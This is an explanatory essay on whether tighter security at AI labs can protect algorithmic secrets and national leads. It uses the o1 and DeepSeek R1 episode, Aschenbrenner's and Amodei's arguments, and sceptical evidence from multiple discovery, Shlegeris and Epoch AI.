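# Can tighter security at AI labs preserve algorithmic leads?

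## What algorithmic secrets are, and what happened with o1 and R1

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or piece of know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build. AI labs such as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hold many of them, and a lab with a good one can for a while build models that its competitors cannot. People disagree about how long that advantage lasts and whether a lab can extend it. Some think these methods can be equivalent to having many times a rival's computing power, and that labs could protect them with serious security. Others think rivals find the same methods so quickly, or infer them so easily from the finished product, that secrecy helps little. Both sides can cite the same episode. In September 2024 OpenAI released a new type of model, o1, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, and published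 a description of how it had built it.

### Compute, data and algorithms

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) attribute modern AI capabilities largely to compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the calculation that developers use to train, test or run AI models, which in practice takes large numbers of specialised chips. Data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the procedures for laying out the model, correcting it as it learns and deciding what to do with it afterwards.

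A better algorithm can stand in for compute. If a lab finds a method that halves the calculation needed to train a model to a given standard, it can do with 10,000 chips what a rival using the older method would need 20,000 chips to do in the same time. Researchers would say the lab has doubled its effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For a company or country that cannot get enough chips, somebody else's method is therefore a partial substitute. Acquiring a tested method may be worth even more than the efficiency gain suggests, because it also saves the compute needed for experiments to develop and test one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how algorithmic research depends on compute.

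The RAND researchers use the term "algorithmic insight" and sort these insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Their examples are mostly methods that were once new and are now public. An algorithmic secret is an insight that its owner has kept private.

Training insights concern the long initial run in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. One finding from 2022, for example, was that developers had tended to build models that were too large and train them on too little data, and that they could get better results from the same amount of compute with smaller models and more data. Post-training insights change a model after that run, usually at a much lower cost. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer uses their preferences to make the model more helpful and better at following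 instructions. Inference insights apply when the finished model is answering questions. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts the next stretch of text and the large model only checks it, which produces the answer sooner.

The definition excludes raw datasets, the models themselves and general textbook knowledge. It covers practical implementation details as well as big ideas, and it can include failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and sorted their remarks into categories. One category, insights as ideas, covers both what a person could pass on in a 30-minute call and knowledge of what does not work. A researcher who knows which five approaches failed can save a new employer a good deal of compute without sharing any code.

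### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

Much of the thinking about security at AI labs began with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. R1 has 671 billion of them, according to the technology news site Verdict. At one byte each, they take up roughly 670 gigabytes. A lab can keep a file that size on a few servers, bar it from laptops and watch for large transfers. A thief who does get the file has a working model and needs only the hardware to run it.

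By contrast, a method can exist in several places at once. The same training recipe may be in code, in internal documents and in the heads of the people who developed it, and each gives an attacker a different way to steal it. Many staff may need to know the recipe to apply it. It may also be very short, like the 2022 finding about compute budgets, which fits in a sentence. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party could have given away the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Size does protect some secrets, since a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize.

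Stealing weights also gives a thief something different from stealing a method. A thief with stolen weights has one model, which they can adapt, but hasn't learned how to build its successor. A stolen method can be used in every model the thief trains afterward. The RAND researchers argue that a rival who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every later language model it trained. A recipe for training a frontier model is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, although that person might sell it to someone who has them. The two kinds of asset also overlap somewhat, because access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it.

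No lab can lock a method in one place, so the main defence is compartmentalization, which limits each person and system to the part of the secrets they need. RAND grades such protection on five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last.

A lab can also lose a secret without a theft or a leak. Another group may independently rediscover the method, or a better technique may make it worthless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time until either happens the insight's shelf life, and they put it at weeks for some innovations and years for others. Outsiders may also be able to infer a method from how the product behaves. A subtle training trick can leave no visible trace, while the RAND researchers' example of something outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer is the concept of reasoning models, which include o1 and R1.

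### Reasoning models and distillation

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The step-by-step working it writes is called its chain of thought. It was public knowledge well before o1 that ordinary models often did better on hard problems when users asked them to go step by step. Reuters' *OpenAI launches new series of AI models with 'reasoning' abilities* (2024) explained at o1's launch that OpenAI had built this behavior into the model, so users no longer had to ask for it.

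Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. On a mathematics problem, the model makes many attempts, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the kind of working that led to right answers more likely. Over many problems, the model's working improves without a human writing out steps for it to copy. Mathematics suits the technique because a numerical answer is right or wrong. Most of what people want help with is harder to score, a difficulty OpenAI researchers raised in an interview with Scientific American.

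*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's post introducing o1, reported that the model had learned to spot its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME exams, which are used to qualify students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem. o1's results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question, so the method falls partly under post-training and partly under inference in RAND's scheme. The post included very little about how to build such a model.

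OpenAI also decided to show users a model-written summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text. It said it had weighed several factors, including competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation.

The competitive worry is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. According to the glossary of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the original technique trained the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to many possible next words, but the term is now commonly used more loosely for training on text the teacher has produced. The looser version doesn't require access to the teacher's internals. A developer can ask a rival's model many questions, save the answers and train on them. If the answers include the full working, the student gets examples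 of how to reason as well as what to conclude.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Frontier Model Forum issue brief on distillation that breaks a developer's terms of use, says that how good the student model becomes depends partly on how many outputs the student's developer can collect and how much compute is available to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher, but that it can spread advanced capabilities quickly, even from models whose weights are private. This is a problem for a lab trying to keep a lead, because a rival can catch up without advancing the state of the art.

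Developers also routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's outputs and released them alongside it.

### From Q* to R1

The public record begins in November 2023, the week OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported for Reuters that OpenAI had made progress on a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Their source told them that the system could solve math problems at the level of grade-school students and that this had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify the claim.

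In July 2024, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* that Q* had a new code name, Strawberry. Its source said that how Strawberry worked was a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI. Reuters had also seen an internal document that described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do, but not how it worked.

OpenAI released an early version of the model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirmed the same day that it was Strawberry. The link to Q* rests on Reuters' anonymous sources.

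On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, which it said performed on a par with o1. The company let anyone download the model's weights, under a licence that allowed others to use R1 commercially and train their own models on its outputs. The accompanying technical paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described a method based on reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers. OpenAI may still have known things that DeepSeek did not, but a method for building this type of model was now public.

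An algorithmic lead is the number of months between one lab having a method working and a given rival having it working. Neither date is normally public, so outsiders use the nearest dates they have, and their estimates vary widely depending on which dates they choose. OpenAI's lead was a little over four months if measured from the release of o1-preview to the release of R1, but about 14 months if measured from the first reports of Q*.

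Both figures are rough. The longer one starts from a news report, and OpenAI must have had something working before its staff could tell journalists about it, which would make the true lead longer. But the 2023 system, which managed grade-school mathematics, was far less capable than the o1 of a year later, so OpenAI probably didn't have the whole method yet. The end date is also uncertain, because DeepSeek had its method working before it published. It released R1-lite-preview in November 2024, and *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rated that preview as comparable to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks. If DeepSeek caught up with that preview, the figures shrink to about two months and about 12.

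The two counts differ by about ten months, during which OpenAI had the project under way but had released nothing. In that period, a rival who wanted the method had to steal it, hear about it from someone inside, or discover it independently with only rumours as a guide. After 12 September 2024, a rival could also buy access to the model and study what it did. Tighter security at a lab hinders some of these routes much more than others, and it does nothing to stop a competitor's own research.

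## The case for locking down the labs

The best-known argument for tighter security comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In June 2024 he published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do complex knowledge work as well as people can, might arrive by 2027, and that the first country to build superintelligence after that would gain a decisive military advantage. In the chapter on security, he argued that American labs were about to let the Chinese state get the methods it needed to compete, but that they could still prevent this.

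### What a stolen method would be worth

Aschenbrenner starts from the claim that better algorithms have mattered about as much to AI progress as more compute. He estimates that algorithms become more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2, so a lab can train a model to a given standard with about a third of the compute it needed a year earlier. These gains compound to a factor of 10 after two years and 100 after four. He separately counts "unhobbling", his term for changes that bring out abilities a model already has, such as letting it use software tools.

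On this trend, a lab whose methods are two years ahead has ten times the effective compute of a rival with the same chips. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default, and estimated that their secrets could easily be worth 10 to 100 times a rival's compute if they defended them. For China, stealing those secrets would be like acquiring a cluster (the linked chips used to train a model) ten or more times larger. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the lead, since a tenfold advantage takes two years and a hundredfold advantage takes four, not counting gains from unhobbling.

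Aschenbrenner compared this with American export controls on advanced chips, which he guessed had made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese labs, at a cost to American investors of hundreds of billions of dollars. At the rate of progress he estimated, a year of better algorithms is also worth roughly three times as much compute. A rival who obtained a year's worth of American methods could therefore cancel the effect of the controls, and he objected that the labs were already leaking about that much.

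The obvious objection in 2024 was that secrets did not seem to matter much, since open-weight models were good and many companies had built decent models of their own. Aschenbrenner argued that this was because the labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, so companies differed mainly in how much money they had raised. Since then, he said, the leading labs had stopped publishing, and almost all frontier progress now happened inside them. He therefore expected wide gaps to open between labs, between countries, and between private and open-weight models.

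He also thought labs were developing the most important secrets at that moment. They were running short of text to train on, and beyond that "data wall" even far more compute would not produce a better model. To get past it, they were exploring reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which is training material that models generate. Aschenbrenner compared what they might find to self-play, in which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself.

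This claim is stronger than the one about efficiency. A rival without an efficient method can make up for it by buying more chips, but no amount of spending can get it past the data wall. Keeping the new method from China might therefore keep China from AGI altogether.

Aschenbrenner concluded that algorithmic secrets needed protection from foreign states years before weights did. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would not have helped China much without the methods used to train it. Stealing the weights of an AGI would be a catastrophe, but nobody had built one yet. The labs were already inventing the methods for building one, and a method stolen in 2024 would stay useful. He still wanted work on protecting weights to start at once, because secure data centres and hardware would take years to develop.

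### Whether labs could keep their secrets

By Aschenbrenner's account, thousands of people across the industry had access to the most important secrets, and the labs did almost nothing to vet them or to keep teams from seeing each other's work. He said researchers talked about their work at San Francisco parties. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them jobs.

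Some of this is hearsay, and the claims about actual spies are weaker still, because they are opinions that outsiders cannot check. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China had fully penetrated every American lab. In October 2026 a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

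Aschenbrenner still thought labs could protect the secrets, because few people need to know them in full. Many staff may know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but he guessed that only dozens at a given lab need the key details of how to make it work. A lab could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely.

He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies that competitors would like to copy. Several people had told him that they could tell a competitor enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep that advantage. This is good evidence that a secret can be both short and safe, at least from commercial rivals. But a trading firm doesn't sell the public access to its strategy, whereas an AI lab earns money by letting people use the model its methods produced.

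Foreign intelligence services are also harder to stop than other trading firms, and Aschenbrenner did not think a lab could hold them off alone. He believed that a secretive hedge fund's practices would help a good deal against ordinary industrial espionage. Against an all-out Chinese effort, he thought only something close to a government project would work, with security clearances, constant monitoring and researchers working in sealed rooms. He took some comfort from his belief that the Chinese leadership had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, so he thought security only had to improve faster than the espionage did.

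His argument has a gap where he separates the idea from the details. His plan protects the details, but he accepts that more people will know the idea. If a capable rival can work out the details once it has heard the idea, the plan protects much less than he hoped.

### The cost of security and the value of a lead

Some people argue that strict security would slow American labs too much to be worthwhile. Aschenbrenner replied that America is better off working at 90% speed and keeping the results than working at full speed and having everything stolen immediately.

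Suppose American labs would find ten new methods in a year at full speed, or nine with strict security. If all ten leak immediately, the labs have no lead. If they keep all nine secret and a rival finds three of them independently, they are six ahead. If the rival would have found eight of the nine anyway, the labs have given up one method to be one ahead, which is a much worse trade-off. So his reply depends on independent rediscovery being slow. He thought it was, because he believed American research was far ahead of everyone else's.

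Aschenbrenner also explained why labs would not do this on their own. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown loses ground to American competitors that don't, while all of them benefit from a longer national lead. This tragedy of the commons gets worse if several labs hold the same method, because a thief can take it from the least careful one. He added that the government would eventually impose a crackdown anyway, and that a sudden one would disrupt research more than gradual tightening.

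Another objection is that the US would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked, because it is faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner thought it too risky to rely on this. China might build power stations and data centres faster and take fewer precautions, in which case equally good models could be enough for it to win.

Even if the US did stay ahead, he argued, the size of the lead would matter. He expected that AI systems would eventually automate AI research and that progress would then become extremely fast. A country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making sure its systems were safe, while a country one or two months ahead could not pause without being overtaken. This gives anyone worried about AI safety a reason to care about leaks, even if they don't see American victory as good in itself.

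### Fermi's graphite

Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from the development of the atomic bomb. The kind of chain reaction physicists were attempting around 1940 needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi, working in the US, finished measurements suggesting that graphite would work. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but in the end he kept the result secret.

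German physicists were also considering graphite, along with heavy water. Early in 1941, Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption incorrectly and concluded that graphite would not work. Without Fermi's figures, the Germans did not catch the mistake, and they pursued heavy water. Aschenbrenner calls this the wrong turn that ultimately doomed the German bomb project.

The story supports less than Aschenbrenner concludes from it. The Germans were already considering graphite, so Fermi's silence hid only a measurement that would have exposed Bothe's error. Had Bothe measured correctly, the secrecy would have achieved nothing. Even given his error, the secrecy doomed the German bomb only if the Germans would have trusted a foreign figure over their own, nobody in Germany would otherwise have found the mistake, and they could have built the enormous plants that a bomb required. Aschenbrenner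 doesn't argue for any of these conditions.

Still, something similar could happen in AI. A lab might try reinforcement learning on a language model, get poor results because of a bug, and give up. Hearing that a competitor had made it work would be enough to make the lab look for its mistake. But a lab reveals that a method works when it launches a product based on it, as OpenAI did with o1. For reasoning models, secrecy like Fermi's could have helped only before that launch.

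### Amodei and other allies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants labs' algorithmic secrets protected. In a March 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal these secrets, said they might be succeeding, and asked the US government to help companies defend themselves.

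Amodei ranks secrets lower than Aschenbrenner did, though. Aschenbrenner had called protecting them a much bigger deal than export controls on chips. In the same interview, Amodei called those controls the most important policy for American national security in any field. At his figure of $100 million, a secret would be worth about a tenth of a $1 billion training budget, far less than a cluster ten times larger, although many such secrets together would be worth more.

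In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he restated a view he had held since 2017, that clever new techniques matter little compared with the amount of compute, the data and a handful of other things. That view is hard to reconcile with alarm about stolen techniques. Both could make sense if most secrets save labs money. When labs spend billions, a few lines of code can be worth $100 million without deciding who leads.

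Amodei's reason for wanting a lead is close to Aschenbrenner's. Shortly after R1 came out, he told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the US were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that making its systems safe. He thought a lead of more than two years was not feasible. Keeping state thieves away from the most powerful models for that long would be "quite challenging" but possible, he said, with help from American counterintelligence and from AI models that were good at cybersecurity.

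By 2026 Anthropic was mainly emphasizing measures other than lab security. Its May policy paper, *2028* (2026), argued that the US and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. It said that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but can't replace it, because labs need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods. If that is right, the case for preventing leaks is also stronger, since a stolen method lets a lab that is short of chips skip those experiments.

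In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and said the US need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. He also wanted measures against China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a hostile article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him as believing that these would widen America's lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years". It also quotes an expert who accuses him of acting for commercial reasons. Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers and would profit from restrictions on them, but this doesn't show that his argument is wrong. A country that chooses to slow down has more to lose from leaks, since a rival can use that time to catch up.

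These arguments all assume that the lead will still exist when it is needed. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a sceptical reply to the May paper, disputes the claim that the actions that settle the contest must be taken within about two years. It points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's date had since moved to 2028. Each delay gives rivals more time to discover today's secrets themselves, so a method guarded in 2024 may be common knowledge by the time it was supposed to be decisive.

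Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a position between the two camps. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) warned that intrusions and insiders could expose algorithmic secrets, and that acting only against distillation would not protect American companies. She also said that Chinese scientists and engineers were innovative, and that policymakers would be wrong to assume their progress came only from theft.

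### How the 2024 predictions turned out

Aschenbrenner was right that the next advance would come from reinforcement learning, as o1 soon showed. Amodei said in March 2025 that reasoning models had reduced the need for new data. He told Patel in his interview that reinforcement learning now gave the same kind of steady gains from scale as the initial training on text.

The critics did worse on this point. In August 2024, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* called it a leap of faith to expect labs to overcome the shortage of data, and maintained that language models could not reason. As evidence against hidden breakthroughs, it cited a statement by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's internal models were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. But OpenAI was already working on Strawberry, the reasoning model it released as o1-preview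 six weeks later. Kannegieter fairly noted that Aschenbrenner had a financial motive, since he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Aschenbrenner had also worked at OpenAI, so his correct forecast may owe something to what he had seen there.

He also predicted that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. DeepSeek released R1 less than eight months after the essay, so a Chinese company had a working method by then, though not necessarily because of a leak. If DeepSeek got there mainly through its own research, better security would not have prevented the outcome Aschenbrenner feared.

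His expectation that American labs would be years ahead has not come true. Anthropic's May 2026 paper put American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated the lead at six to nine months and said it might be around 18 months if Chinese developers were not distilling American models. Even 18 months is less than the two years it takes to gain a tenfold advantage on Aschenbrenner's trend. Amodei once suggested spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. Doing that with a lead of six to nine months would leave three months at most.

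These estimates come from a company with an interest in the policy. They compare whole models, so they reflect chips and data as well as methods. They may also be too low if they count only public models. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners.

Aschenbrenner had said that the lead would be worth 10 to 100 times a rival's compute only if the labs defended their secrets, and he thought they were failing to. A short lead is therefore not evidence against him, because he can always blame leaks, or for him, because quick rediscovery would produce the same result. Chhabra's explanation is distillation, which needs no leak from inside the lab. Chhabra (2025) had earlier told the Senate that of the three critical resources, energy, talent and compute, China meaningfully lagged only on compute. That is a less comfortable starting point than Aschenbrenner's,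 in which America was far ahead in research.

The forecast that open-weight models would fall far behind has fared worst. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described it as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. A gap may still open, because Anthropic observed in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private. If it does, that withholding will be part of the reason.

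## The case that secrecy buys little

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if rivals are slow to discover American methods on their own. Sceptics think rivals are quick, but they often combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that several groups tend to reach the same idea at about the same time, so protecting one group's notes does not stop the others. The second is that the labs hold few important secrets, so there is little to protect. The third is that knowing something works is a large part of discovering it, so a lab reveals much of its secret when it launches a product. A person can believe any of these without the others. For example, someone who thinks launches reveal methods may also think that secrecy works well until the launch.

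### Ideas that several groups reach at once

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that different people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), and argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

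Merton had gone further two years earlier. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as saying that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once is the case that needs explaining. It also recounts his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings were unknown after his death, and other scientists then made them again. He is a fair historical parallel to a lab with a secret, since keeping his results to himself only delayed their discovery by others.

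In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) offer similar evidence. They searched citation data for groups of papers that had independently displaced the same older reference, counted each group as a multiple discovery, and concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples. But two papers can displace the same older work without containing the same idea, so their measure may overstate how likely a rival is to find a particular method.

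AI seems to meet Merton's conditions well. The leading labs learned from the same published research, hire from one another and compete on the same tests. Researchers also duplicate important work much more often than ordinary work, according to *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy's review of evidence across the sciences. In structural biology, where researchers register the protein structures they have solved, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Every lab can already see that a cheaper way to train a large model would be valuable, so many people are likely to be looking for one.

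In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Firms have strong commercial reasons to prevent this, and a sceptic can ask why AI labs would do better.

Mansfield was measuring how fast information leaked, though, not whether rivals had the same idea. Someone who favours tighter security can take his figures as evidence that ordinary corporate secrecy is poor. The delays are also long by AI standards. Even 12 months is longer than Chhabra's estimate of the whole American lead over China. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which measures the spread of ideas by the most common delay before a citation, gives even longer delays of 3.3 years between firms for science and 4.8 years for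 technology. A firm can hear of an idea long before citing it, which probably explains some of the difference.

### How much the labs are hiding

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and talks regularly to researchers at the leading labs. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he guessed that seeing everything an employee normally sees at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful to him as a crystal ball showing what he would know anyway 2.5 months later. Company staff he had asked gave a similar median answer.

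He thought technical advances had historically been the least important kind of inside knowledge, and that the companies did not have much "secret sauce". His main evidence was that open-weight models were not far behind closed ones, despite being developed with less compute and worse data. Anyone can study an open-weight model, and its developers often explain how they trained it, so outsiders can learn about much of the training process without access to a leading lab.

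Shlegeris could name only a few algorithmic secrets that had mattered for safety. One was the 2022 finding about model size and training data, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published it, so it was also a multiple in Merton's sense. Another was the use of reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which OpenAI was secretive about at first, although Shlegeris had heard that it wrongly assumed the other companies already knew. The third was that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not produce massive gains. All three are now fairly public, and he suspected that fewer such secrets remained.

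Shlegeris's estimate has a serious limitation for the argument about security, because he was asking which information would help him make AI go well, whereas a rival wants to know how to build better models. He thought that none of the publicly known changes to model design since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, were important for understanding alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. But some of those changes made models much cheaper to train or run. A secret that counts for nothing in his estimate could therefore help DeepSeek a great deal.

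The estimate also comes from an unusually well-informed outsider. Shlegeris hears industry gossip, and researchers occasionally tell him things that seem to be leaks of important proprietary information. His figure of 2.5 months already accounts for what he learns this way, so a developer without such contacts might be further behind. Joining a lab wouldn't teach him everything, because companies keep some information from their own staff. He estimated that becoming a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

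He was also not very sure of the number, and he noted that open-weight developers had probably relied heavily on distillation, so the small gap in performance understates how far behind their methods are. He expected the inside advantage to grow if AI systems began to speed up AI research. A company confident of its lead could then delay its releases, and two months of information would cover much more progress than it does today.

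One reader who replied to the essay had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets out of public research, and that methods spread much more readily between labs than from labs to open-source developers. The reader could not reconcile this with how closely open models trailed. Perhaps distillation helped open models more than Shlegeris thought, perhaps those models were worse than they looked, or perhaps the secrets did not matter much. If methods do spread this way, a secret might give one American lab little advantage over another but still help keep them all ahead of everyone else, which is the lead Aschenbrenner cared about most.

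### Knowing that it can be done

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suggests that when one lab makes a breakthrough, the others realise they could do it too and work hard on their own version. It compares this to what happened after Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954, when other runners soon did the same.

News of a competitor's success can save a lab time. Suppose a lab has ten promising directions and can explore only one at a time. If exactly one works and the lab tries them in random order, it will find that one on its fifth or sixth try on average. If a competitor's product makes clear which direction works, the lab can start there. The lab saves less when the product reveals that something is possible but gives no hint of how.

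Epoch AI's best example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to it in accuracy. On proteins from the CASP14 prediction competition, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 graphics processors, using about half as much compute as DeepMind by Epoch AI's estimate.

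RoseTTAFold's developers knew not only that AlphaFold 2 worked but also, in outline, how it was built, including what kind of data it took in and the general type of network it used. They did not know the specific design, the training innovations or the loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training). DeepMind published these details on the day RoseTTAFold came out.

This is close to a test of Aschenbrenner's plan to guard the details of a breakthrough. Without them, a small academic group got most of the way in seven months but fell ten points short, which suggests that the details had some value. A better-funded team might have closed the gap faster or might have needed the details just as much, and one case is not enough to tell which.

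Reasoning models are the obvious example in AI itself. Several labs, including DeepSeek, released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. An Epoch AI writer had also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and found this plausible. Even if the rumor is true, two weeks would understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

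### Why catching up still takes time

The history of multiple discovery shows that different people reach the same ideas independently, but a lab wants to know whether this happens within months. Merton was cautious about timing and wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions nobody had identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it without success, so they cannot tell how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given period.

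If the discoverer of an ordinary research idea drops it, others can take a very long time to publish it. Clancy estimated that someone else gets the result first on about 2 to 3% of academic projects. If that were also the chance each year of someone else publishing a dropped idea, the idea would more likely than not stay unpublished for the next 20 years. To illustrate how much sooner others might publish important ideas, he tried a rate of 10% a year, which cuts the chance of a 20-year wait to 12%.

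Even that would be slow for AI. For a rival to have an even chance of finding a method within six months, the annual rate would have to be 75%. That rate is not absurd for the most obvious targets, because the leading labs put far more people and money into a few shared problems than most sciences do, but the historical record doesn't establish it.

Capable researchers can also miss each other's results for decades. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation from Americans. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the isolation ended, he found that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on similar problems. The parallel with AI is loose because the two sides were often working on different questions, and neither could buy access to a product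 based on the other's results.

Sceptics have a good answer to some of this, which is that a rival only needs a method that gives a similar gain, not the same method. Clancy concluded that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust and that the branches and twigs are fragile. A lab's particular data-preparation recipe may be a twig that nobody would ever reproduce exactly, but that hardly matters if a competitor finds a different one that works about as well.

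How quickly others rediscover a method depends on how many groups can run the necessary experiments. A lab has to test whether a method still works at a larger scale, and Epoch AI says experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI labs. It notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. A shortage of chips can push developers to find more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several, but Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute innovate faster overall. If a method proves useful only in very large experiments, a handful of organisations could rediscover it and the rest would have to wait to hear about it.

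Even a rival that fully learned a method on launch day would need time to use it. Epoch AI supposes that the rival would need about three months for a training run, plus time to work out which techniques matter, and that the leading labs would keep improving during the run. This delay would slow rivals even without tight security, so a lab that published everything at launch would still be ahead of any competitor that had to train a new model from scratch.

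### Copying and the compute gap

More broadly, Epoch AI doubts whether copying lets a smaller developer compete at all. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Copied methods that helped both sides equally would leave that gap in place, so they would have to help the smaller companies much more than the larger ones to close it.

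Large labs also pick up methods from others by reading academic papers, and they can study open models. Researchers move from smaller labs to bigger ones as well as the other way. Copying hasn't freed smaller companies from doing their own research, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

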